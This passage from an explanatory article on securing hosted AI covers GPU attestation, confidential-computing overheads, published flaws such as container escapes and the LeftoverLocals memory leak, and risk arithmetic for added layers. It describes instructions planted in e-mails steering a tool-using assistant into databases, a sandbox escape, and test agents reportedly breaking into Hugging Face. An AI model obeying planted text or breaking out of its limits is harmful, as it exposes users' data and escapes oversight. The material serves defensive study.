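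The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes many of the standards for trusted hardware, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that cloud customers no longer accept that the operator alone should secure the machines, and expect remote proof that the machines are genuine and in the right state. The chip maker Nvidia argues in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that the parties sharing a data centre have little reason to trust one another. The model's owner fears that the operator will copy the weights, the customer fears that the owner or the operator will read its data, and the operator cannot be sure that a tenant's software is harmless.

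These are sellers of the technology, but some buyers want it too. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, cites a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. The same month, OpenAI put confidential computing on accelerators first in its list of the secure infrastructure that advanced AI needs.

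### From a fixed key to a signed report

The chain begins with a unique secret key that the manufacturer burns into each chip, along with a certificate it issues for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Nvidia's H100, only a security processor inside the chip can read the secret key. Much of the same team wrote *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

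With secure boot, when the power comes on, the chip runs a short program from read-only memory, which no update can alter. That program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of code before starting it, and each piece then does the same for the one after it. However, secure boot may still accept an old version of the manufacturer's own code, including one with a flaw that attackers have since learned to exploit.

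Measured boot records which version started. It relies on a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. The chip has a register R that starts at zero. Before a piece of code m runs, the piece before it updates the register:

R ← H(R ‖ H(m))

The sign ‖ means the two numbers written one after the other. Software can change R only by applying this update, because there is no command for setting R to a chosen value. R returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

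Suppose a machine starts a boot loader, then an accelerator driver, then the program that runs the model. A real fingerprint has 256 bits, but we use two digits here to make the example easier to follow. To combine R with a new fingerprint, we write them as one four-digit number, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The boot loader's fingerprint is 12, the driver's is 25, and the model program's is 31. An attacker has altered one line of the driver, which changes its fingerprint to 26.

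| Code about to start | R with the genuine driver | R with the altered driver |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 0012 → 47 | 0012 → 47 |
| Driver | 4725 → 08 | 4726 → 50 |
| Model program | 0831 → 18 | 5031 → 72 |

The model program is identical in both cases, but R ends at 72 instead of 18. The altered driver can't remove its own entry, because the boot loader recorded it before the driver ran. It can only add more entries. With the toy hash, the driver could hide the change by adding an entry of 33, which brings R from 72 back to 18. With a 256-bit hash, an attacker would need about 10⁷⁷ attempts to find such an entry.

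A remote verifier needs to learn R without trusting the software that passes it on. The verifier sends a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs R together with that number. An intruder can't resend a good report saved earlier, because it contains a different random number. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares R with a reference value for the approved software.

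The H100 reports 64 measurements instead of one. Nvidia publishes the reference values for each version of its driver and firmware, and the verifier rejects the GPU if a measurement does not match any of the allowed values. Five certificates link the key that signs the report to Nvidia's root certificate. Some of them reach the verifier through the driver, which may be compromised, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root. It also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

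As the Trusted Computing Group points out, a verifier that only writes the result of the comparison to a log that nobody reads has no effect on security. The verifier has to use the result to grant or withhold something, such as a decryption key or permission to join the cluster. An operator can then block the two-year-old driver by deleting its reference value from the list. Every machine that still runs that driver loses access until someone updates the driver.

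A match shows only that the machine runs the version on the list. The group concedes that a software fingerprint means little to a customer unless it is tied to something like an audit. It suggests that vendors pay for one audit that all their customers can rely on, or publish their programs and enter each release in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite. The log doesn't guarantee that anybody has read the code, but an operator who installs a malicious version can no longer hide it. False alarms matter here as much as they do for a supervisor, since one wrong result could lead an operator to scrap working hardware worth millions.

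### From boot to answer on a shared GPU

Suppose the provider of the customer-service assistant rents GPUs from a cloud operator and wants to keep the weights and the customers' e-mails from that operator. A GPU cannot protect them alone. Intel (2026) explains in the documentation for its attestation service that the GPU depends on a TEE in the CPU to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between the two.

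The provider therefore starts with a *confidential virtual machine*, which processors from Intel and AMD can create. The processor encrypts this virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. The provider's serving software runs inside, where the operator can't read it.

The GPU then restarts in confidential mode, which activates a firewall inside the chip. To find out what the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 4.2 million addresses in the range through which a host normally controls an H100. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 1,042 addresses (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia hasn't published what those 1,042 addresses do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why the host needs them.

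The firewall also closes off most of the GPU's memory, for instance 90% of it, so the host's software can't reach the data there even though it is unencrypted. Nvidia's design does not cover someone who opens the chip's package and probes the memory inside.

Next, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU set up an authenticated session. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Commands, data and error messages use separate keys, usually with a different key for each direction. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two sides exchange data through a *staging buffer* in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. The operator can read the buffer, but most of the data in it is encrypted, though Gu and colleagues showed that some headers remain readable. A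 counter that advances with every message lets the receiver reject old messages that the operator has copied and resent.

The weights are still encrypted in storage at this point. In Nvidia's reference design, a server outside the machine, called the *key broker*, holds the decryption key. A program in the virtual machine collects signed evidence about the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with the reference values. If everything matches, the broker sends back a token, the program exchanges it for the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory.

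The evidence has to cover both the processor and the GPU. If the broker checked only the GPU, a dishonest operator could attach a genuine H100 to an ordinary virtual machine and read the weights there. Intel's service verifies the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia. Its sample result for a pair of GPUs shows that, for each one, debugging is off, secure boot is on, the random number is correct, and the driver and firmware match their reference values.

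This makes the assistant depend on companies that previously had no part in running it. If Nvidia's attestation service does not respond, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and a new server can't obtain its key. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids calling Nvidia's attestation service, but it still gets the reference values and the certificates' status from Nvidia. An outage should not affect servers that already have the key, since attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

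The company's software can now encrypt a customer's question and send it to the virtual machine. The provider has to set up this encrypted connection itself, because Nvidia's design does not protect network traffic between applications. The virtual machine decrypts the question, turns it into tokens (the numbered word fragments the model computes on), encrypts those for the GPU and places them in the staging buffer. The GPU decrypts them and computes the answer, which returns the same way. When the driver later frees the GPU memory used for this exchange, the security processor overwrites it so that the next tenant cannot read the data.

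### Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin and the alternatives

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with confidential computing, a feature Nvidia released in 2023. At first the feature worked with only one GPU per virtual machine. The largest models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Nvidia later added a mode for Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four switches. This mode attests all twelve chips but leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted to save time, so someone who can tap those links could read it.

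Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Nvidia also planned to remove the staging buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine verifies the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the connection. In mid-2026, TDISP was still not available on the Blackwell system tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

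Nvidia's Rubin platform extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A company representative quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* credited the confidential-computing feature of Nvidia's own CPUs with making this possible. A model too large for eight GPUs could then run entirely inside one TEE. So far, these claims come from Nvidia, not from outside tests.

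Other accelerators offer less protection than Nvidia's, at least in the public documentation that elsiejang1 reviewed around the start of 2026. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through an encrypted connection but have no TEE of their own. Google's newest TPU has a root of trust and secure boot, but a Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google DeepMind's safety framework had already listed TPUs with this feature under its highest security level in 2024. Amazon can verify a server's software before decrypting a model there, but its Trainium and Inferentia chips have no equivalent of Nvidia's protection.

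The review treats the lack of memory encryption on Google's and Amazon's chips as a main shortcoming, but the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory either. The H100 differs from those chips in combining a firewall against the host, a signed report from the GPU and an encrypted session that ends inside the GPU.

The differences matter to companies that run one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever machine protects them least. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described a fallback for accelerators without a TEE, in which a protected program on the ordinary processor stands between the accelerator and everything else. They acknowledge that this isn't fully secure.

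### What the protection costs

Encryption takes time, and providers probably won't use it if it halves their capacity. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, measured the loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, using a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. With ten requests a second sent to Mistral-7B, a small language model, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 15.0%, and the first token took 22% longer to arrive. With five requests a second sent to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reduction was 17.5%, and the first token took 28% longer.

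Wang and colleagues themselves give the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the lower, confidential figure. Their percentages are more useful to a buyer because they show how much extra capacity would make up for the loss. They also raised the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stopped growing. With Qwen3, that happened at 32 requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because only the confidential system was already full. A provider that measured the slowdown only under light load would be unprepared for that delay.

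Asad and Grunseid looked for the cause on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures, but their method is careful. They ran each test on one machine with confidential mode on and off and changed nothing else. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slowed down. Most of the loss on a single GPU came from sending it commands from the processor. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, because it has to pass through the encrypted channel.

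Generating one token for each user can take nearly 200 commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands, the step took 2,644 microseconds in ordinary mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. When the program recorded the sequence beforehand and submitted it as a single command, the times fell to 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds, respectively.

Real serving software records only parts of the sequence. With Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight requests, it still sent about 185 commands per step. At 12.25 extra microseconds each, these should add 2.27 milliseconds. The measured step grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. A larger batch makes each step longer but doesn't add commands, so the relative loss shrinks. Asad and Grunseid expect a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes that providers normally use.

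Throughput also falls in confidential mode when the GPU returns each new token to the processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode the software waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. In unmodified SGLang, a popular serving program, this reduced throughput by 34% to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss.

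The table gives the reduction in throughput relative to ordinary mode.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% |
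| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| Nvidia | HGX B300 server, modified software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Nvidia advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance. Its own table covers 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Two reach 98%, and the average loss is 3.9%. That loss is still small, and it agrees reasonably well with what Asad and Grunseid measured on similar software.

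The worst and best results in the table both come from a single B200, so the table doesn't show that Blackwell solved a problem that Hopper had. These two results don't isolate the effect of the software either, because the models differ and a large model's longer steps hide a fixed delay better. But Asad and Grunseid report that the modified software cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so their loss may have come from the chip, the serving software or both.

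The loss also depends on the kind of work. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt and much less for each token of the answer. The 3% loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was with answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, which is probably closer to the length of a customer-service assistant's replies, the loss was 14.4%. In training, where GPUs exchange data all the time, the loss was 10% to 13% with the usual 16-bit numbers, and training took 24% longer with a faster 8-bit format.

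### A model that only one device can decrypt

The tank's neural network runs on a small computer beside the equipment, where anyone who can open the cabinet could remove the storage and copy it. The vendor can encrypt the model file, but then the device needs the decryption key, and a thief who copies the storage would copy the key too. *Hardware-bound decryption* solves this by making the key depend on a secret inside the chip.

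Suppose the device's chip contains a secret D that its circuits can use but no software can read. The vendor encrypts the weights with a model key M. When engineers install the device, they start it with the approved software, so that R has its proper final value, which was 18 in the earlier example. The chip then computes a second key K from the secret and the register, and uses it to encrypt M:

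K = H(D ‖ R), W = Enc(K, M)

The device stores only W and the encrypted model. At every later start, the chip computes K again from D and the current R, recovers M from W and decrypts the model. If someone has altered the driver, R ends at 72, so the chip computes a different K and cannot recover M from W. Recovery also fails if someone has moved the storage to another device, because D is different. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip specified by the Trusted Computing Group, has a similar function called *sealing*, in which the chip keeps the expected R and releases the key only if the current value matches it.

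This works without a network connection, unlike the key broker in the data centre, so it suits a plant that keeps its controllers off the internet. If the vendor also uses encryption that detects changes, the device rejects a model file in which an intruder has altered even one weight. But it won't detect changes the intruder makes in memory after decryption. And unless that memory is also inside a TEE, someone who breaks into the running operating system can read the decrypted weights.

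This also gives the plant more ways to lose its controller. A new driver changes R, so before each update the engineers have to work out the new value and encrypt M for it. If they forget, the device can't decrypt its network at the next start. If the chip fails, its replacement has a different D, and the plant has to wait until the vendor encrypts M again. The fallback controller must therefore be able to start without the key. Otherwise, nothing could close the valve after a botched update.

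For a tank, this may be more than the job requires. A signature on the model file is enough to detect tampering, although it doesn't stop a thief from studying a copy. For a company that sells the same controller to hundreds of plants, or puts an expensive model in its customers' devices, the extra protection could easily be worthwhile.

### A genuine machine running a mistaken model

Anchoring trust in hardware works best against someone who changes the system or looks inside it. If an operator installs an altered driver or serving program, the measurements change and the machine never receives the model key. An operator who leaves the software alone but tries to read the customers' e-mails finds that the memory and traffic are encrypted.

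A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model is hard to catch, because the GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the model's weights. To identify the model, the customer needs a program in the virtual machine that computes the fingerprint of the weights before loading them, and that program must also be measured. The provider normally writes it. If the customer can't inspect the code or rely on someone who has, even a perfect measurement shows only that the provider's program is running, and that program may be storing every prompt. The cloud operator is easier to exclude, because the provider can check the operator's machine against software it knows.

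Attestation also cannot catch honest mistakes in approved software. The compiler bug in Anthropic's postmortem sometimes dropped the most probable next word. If a provider approves a version with such a bug, that version's fingerprint goes on the list of reference values, and every server running it passes attestation. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad software update can make a whole fleet unsafe even if the hardware is trustworthy. Nvidia's design is not meant to protect against flaws in the application.

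None of this corrects a model that errs. An e-mail with planted instructions reaches the assistant through the proper encrypted channel, and a wrong date for a legal deadline goes out through the same channel. The tank's three possible failures are bad training, a bit flip and a tampered weight. Measured boot and hardware-bound decryption can catch only the tampered weight, and only if the intruder changed it in storage and the device has since restarted.

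But they can protect the supervisor that catches all three. If the boot process measures the tank's supervisor along with the driver, an intruder who rewrites the supervisor's stored program changes R. A remote verifier can then raise an alarm, and the device no longer decrypts its network. This meets only part of Sha's condition that nothing may corrupt the simple component, because an intruder who alters the supervisor in memory while it runs leaves R unchanged.

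## The case that every added layer can be attacked

People who distrust added layers start from the fact that measured boot catches an altered driver but not a flaw in the genuine one. An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it without altering the driver, and the machine still passes attestation. Drivers, security processors and the programs that check a language model's tools are all code, and much of that code has more power over the machine than the model does.

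An AI system needs more software than an ordinary program. A web shop's ordering program needs an operating system, a database and some libraries. If the shop hosts its own language model, it adds a GPU driver, the GPU's firmware, a toolkit that connects programs to the GPU, a program that serves the model, a monitoring service and the software that links the model to its tools.

Whether another layer raises or lowers the risk depends largely on where it sits. Suppose an attacker has a 3% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any one component before the operator fixes it. If seven components each give full control of the machine, the attacker has a 19% chance (1 − 0.97⁷) of getting in through at least one of them. If the attacker instead has to break through two barriers, one behind the other, the chance is 0.09% (0.03²). Both figures assume that the components fail independently,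 but two barriers that share a library may well fail together. Sceptics argue that most layers in a real AI system resemble the seven components, and they cite a long list of published flaws. Security staff rate such flaws on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical.

### Attacks by another customer on the same machine

A GPU program keeps the numbers it is working on in a small, fast area called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, found that many GPUs did not clear this area between programs, so a program could read whatever the previous one had left there. The attacker needed only permission to run a program on the same GPU. The academic version, also titled *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), describes an attacker listening in on another user's conversation with a language model, even when the two users' programs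 ran in separate containers.

On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time it ran a piece of the victim's program, or about 181 MB per query for a model with 7 billion weights. The leaked fragments of weights were enough to identify the victim's public model, so the attacker could download a full copy. To choose each word, the model multiplies its last set of weights by a short list of numbers, and this list was small enough to leak whole. The attacker could repeat the multiplication with the leaked list and the downloaded weights to recover the word. The stolen text contained occasional errors, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name, but was easy to follow.

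The demonstration has limits, because it assumed a public model and the team replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more conventional version to keep the attack simple. But the leak was widespread. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found it on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs, while Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs did not have the flaw. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination corrected its driver kit. AMD was still looking for a remedy when the report came out. Programmers could also clear the memory themselves, but a compiler may delete the clearing step because nothing later in the program appears to need it.

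Cloud providers often separate their customers with *containers*, which package a program with the libraries it needs and keep it apart from other programs. But all containers on a machine share the host's operating system. Nvidia's Container Toolkit prepares each container to use the GPU by running a helper program with full rights on the host. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that the helper accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious customer could use those settings to make the helper run their own code and take over the host, along with every other customer's data and models. Nvidia's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and denial of service among the possible results.

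In May 2025, Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit at a hacking contest in Berlin. The flaw, which let an attacker escape from a container, was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia published its bulletin in July, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. A firewall would not have helped, because the attack came inside a container that the customer was entitled to run. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before.

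The deeper layers, the driver and the firmware, also have flaws. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in one bulletin, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The GPU driver, including its firmware and the part that runs inside the operating system's core, had 98 of them. Nvidia rated 63 of these high and 35 medium, and the possible consequences include running an attacker's code and leaking data. The other 16 were in vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The most severe flaw, with a score of 9.9, was in the part of the vGPU software that runs on Linux hosts, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). New driver versions fix the flaws, but a server with the old driver would normally have passed attestation the day before the disclosure. The total of 114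 is weak evidence of how often attackers break in, since it also depends on how hard people look for flaws.

A chip's circuits may also accept commands without checking who sent them. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the control input of an open-source accelerator that Nvidia designed, and sent it 31 requests that carried no proof that the sender was authorized. The control input forwarded 30 of them to the accelerator's internal units, and the other had an address that belongs to no unit. Hasan and colleagues do not call this a vulnerability, because the surrounding chip may filter requests first. They suggest adding a check in the surrounding chip or at the control input. If the tank's small computer used such an accelerator without a filter, any program that could reach the control input might change how the network runs.

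### Attacks from the network

Outsiders reach a hosted model through its serving software. In 2025, Wiz found several flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used serving program, that together let a stranger take over the server without a password. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* traces the attack to an error message that revealed the name of a private memory area. Another feature accepted that name without checking who owned the area, which gave the stranger access to the server's internal data. Wiz withheld the details of the attack's last step. The Hacker News (2025) gives two of the flaws severity scores of 8.1 and 7.5, neither of which counts as critical alone, although the combination clearly was. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07, published in August 2025.

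An intruder on the customer-service assistant's server could have stolen the model or read customers' questions. The intruder could also have changed the answers after the model produced them, without having to trick it.

vLLM, another popular serving program, had a similar problem in 2026. Many language models now accept images and video, so their servers need decoders for those formats. Red Hat, a software company that ships vLLM in its own products, traces the flaw to a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. Again an error message made the attack easier. Operating systems place data at random positions in memory so that an attacker has to guess where it is, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, records that the message cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. Orca Security, a security company, gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and said that nobody had publicly confirmed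 an attack. Version 0.14.1 fixes it. A service that handled only text could have left the decoder out.

Engineers add monitoring services to detect overheating and memory errors in GPUs. Nvidia's service, DCGM Exporter, publishes each GPU's temperature, workload and faults for other software to collect. Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published these readings to the internet without encryption or a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported on more than 12,000 GPUs worth about $100 million.

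About a quarter of the machines also exposed diagnostic pages meant for programmers. A stranger could request these so often that the monitor ran out of memory and crashed, and the load might slow the model on the same machine. Lava first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the fault with Nvidia's official version. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026. A monitor that only reads the GPUs can't change the assistant's answers, so the main harm is an outage, or a hardware fault that nobody notices. Operators can avoid most of this risk by keeping the service on a private network.

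Servers usually also contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, a program that runs on many of these controllers. The flaw could give an attacker full control without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists consequences including altered firmware, hardware destroyed by excess voltage and endless restarts. Security software on the server can't detect the intruder, because the controller runs beneath the operating system.

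Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0. On 25 June 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. The list had never included a flaw in a management controller before. US agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw, according to NVD. AMI, the maker of MegaRAC, had released patches on 11 March, but Network World reported after CISA's announcement that some companies were still waiting for complete patches from their vendors.

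This case is the strongest evidence of actual attacks. But ordinary servers have the same controllers, so the case doesn't show that AI systems need riskier components. Eclypsium, which sells protection for such controllers, argues that the stakes are higher with AI because operators also use the controllers to monitor GPU temperatures and power across thousands of servers.

### Flaws in the protection itself

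Most of the flaws described so far were in software that makes the system work. The sceptics' argument is harder to answer when the flaw is in a safeguard.

Some downloaded models come with their own program code, and vLLM has a setting that forbids running it. In 2026, Red Hat reported that vLLM ignored this setting for two families of models, so a malicious model could run code on a server whose operator had prohibited it. NVD (2026) describes another vLLM check against malicious models, which disappeared when the operator ran Python in its optimised mode. Version 0.22.0 fixes this second flaw. In both cases, operators probably believed they had a protection that was missing.

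Nvidia's OpenShell is a *sandbox* for AI agents, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports two critical flaws in it, both scored 9.9, one of which let a program escape the sandbox. Nvidia released updates on 25 August 2026 for these and 16 other flaws in OpenShell and NemoClaw, a related product. Researchers had used a NemoClaw flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own machine, and permanently change a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

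Hardware safeguards have also failed. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* describes an attack that flipped bits on Nvidia workstation cards, despite their error-correcting memory, and took over the host computer.

### When a wrong output becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To connect it to conventional software, a programmer describes the available tools in the model's input and specifies a format for requesting one. When the model writes text in that format, a conventional program reads the tool's name and the values to use, then runs the tool. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues.

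The tool runs with the permissions of the program's account, no matter who wrote the text that led to the request. Suppose the assistant answers questions about orders by writing commands in SQL, the usual language for databases. A customer asks for all orders sent to his address, and the model writes a command that leaves out the flat number. The database then returns his neighbours' orders too, whereas without tools the mistake would only have produced a wrong sentence. If the account can also change records, a worse mistake could delete them.

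Instructions planted in an e-mail can reach the database by the same route, because the assistant already has its password. Smith and Ingram give several real examples. A component of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, turned maths questions into Python code and ran whatever the model wrote, so a question could make it run any program. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could leak data through the documents Copilot consults for its answers. If a website displays a model's answer without cleaning it first, a visitor's browser may run part of the answer as a script.

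Smith and Ingram conclude that designers should limit all automation in agents. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so agents can also harm people who never chose to use them.

Programmers have a partial remedy much older than language models. They can give the assistant one fixed query with a blank for the order number, instead of letting it write SQL, and restrict the database account to reading the logged-in customer's records. The model may still fill in the wrong number, but then the query returns nothing. CaMeL's interpreter applies the same principle to whole plans.

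### Counting the risk before and after a change

A list of flaws doesn't tell an operator whether a particular layer is worth having. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, offer a method of calculating this. They divide the system into blocks, which may be hardware, software or both, and arrange them in levels according to how directly an attacker can reach them. The analyst then estimates three kinds of probability for each type of attack:

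- pᵢ is the probability that the attack comes in at block i;
- qᵢ is the probability that block i fails to keep it out;
- qⱼᵢ is the probability that block j fails to keep out an attack that has already taken block i.

If the attack can pass from i to j by only one path, the probability that it takes this path and succeeds is

pᵢ · qᵢ · qⱼᵢ

An attack can take many paths through a real system, some of them circular, so Camacho and colleagues use a simulation. It picks an entry point at random, decides whether that block holds, and lets the attack spread to neighbouring blocks. It then adds up the repair costs of every block hit, but counts only the longest outage as downtime because the blocks are down at the same time. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of possible losses for a year.

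The probabilities come from data where available and from experts' estimates otherwise. For deliberate attacks, the method also estimates what the attacker wants. It assumes that attackers know which defences are in place and pick the target with the greatest expected gain, which may be a competitor's system.

Camacho and colleagues illustrate this with a company that rents out automated vehicles and has €3,400 to spend on protection. With only compulsory insurance, the company has a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best of 12 affordable combinations of defences lowers that threshold to €59,520. It costs €2,300 and consists of the basic insurance, a module that protects the vehicle's AI from doctored inputs, and a package for installing updates and detecting intruders. The second-best combination costs more, at €2,950, but leaves almost twice the expected loss. The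 example simplifies a real case and its amounts depend on the chosen probabilities, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well such defences work in general.

There is a problem with the shortcut that Camacho and colleagues use to compare defences quickly. They calculate the probability of a year without loss as

s = 1 − s₀ · e^−(α₁ + α₂ + …)

where s₀ is the probability of a loss with no defences and each α is the effectiveness of one defence. If every α is positive, each added defence makes a loss less likely, however many flaws it contains. This formula therefore can't represent the sceptics' objection. The full simulation can, provided the analyst draws every defence as a block of its own, with its own chance of being the way in.

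### The hosted assistant with tools and shared accelerators

Suppose the customer-service assistant first runs on the company's own accelerators and has no tools. An outsider who wants the customer records has to break into the serving software and then get from the server to the database. If 2% of attempts succeed at the first step and 10% of those succeed at the second, 0.2% of all attempts reach the records.

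The company then connects the assistant to its database and moves it to accelerators shared with other customers. The outsider can now also plant text for the model to read, or rent space on the same machine and try to escape from a container. The second step also becomes easier because the server now holds the database password. The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the sum works.

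| Way in | Share of attempts | Entry fails | Attack reaches the records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Text that the model reads | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Another customer's container | 20% | 3% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.6% |

An attempt is now 28 times as likely to succeed, and planted text causes nearly all of the increase. Attackers will probably also try more often, because an assistant that can issue refunds is a more attractive target.

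Suppose the company adds an interpreter that checks each tool call, and only 1% of the attacks that mislead the model still get through to the records. The planted-text row falls from 5.0% to 0.1%, and the total to 0.7%. The interpreter can also be attacked, so it needs its own row. Suppose a tenth of all attempts move from planting text to attacking the interpreter, and breaking it always gives access to the records. The interpreter would have to fail in 49% of those attempts before the company was worse off than without it.

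Virtual machines between customers would have to be much more reliable, because they guard against only 0.3 percentage points of the total. Suppose they cut successful escapes from 3% of attempts to 0.3%, but half of the attackers in that row attack the vGPU software instead, and breaking it gives the same access to the records as an escape does now. The company is then worse off if more than about 6% of attacks on that software succeed.

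This calculation covers only one goal, the theft of customer records. An operator would repeat it for outages, stolen weights and wrong payments, and would also count benefits unrelated to attackers. The table lists the main entries on both sides.

| Change | Risk removed | Risk added | Documented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for orders and refunds | The model guesses at facts it could look up | A wrong output becomes a query or a payment | LangChain, Copilot |
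| Shared accelerators | An outage when the company's only server fails | Other customers can read leftover memory or escape from a container | LeftoverLocals, Container Toolkit |
| Virtual machines between customers | An escape from a container exposes everyone on the host | Flaws in the software that divides the GPU | vGPU software, 9.9 |
| Interpreter or sandbox for tools | Most actions that planted text could cause | Errors in the checks, or an escape | OpenShell, 9.9 |
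| GPU monitoring | Overheating and faults that nobody notices | Public data about the machines, and crashes | DCGM Exporter, 8.2 |
| Remote management | Long outages while staff travel to the site | Full control beneath the operating system | MegaRAC, 10.0 |
| Confidential computing | The operator reads prompts and weights | Flaws in the TEE, and dependence on the attestation service | |

### When a layer pays for itself

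People who favour protective layers can reply that a layer is worth having if it is smaller and better isolated than what it protects. A small program has fewer places for mistakes, and an isolated one gives attackers fewer ways to reach it.

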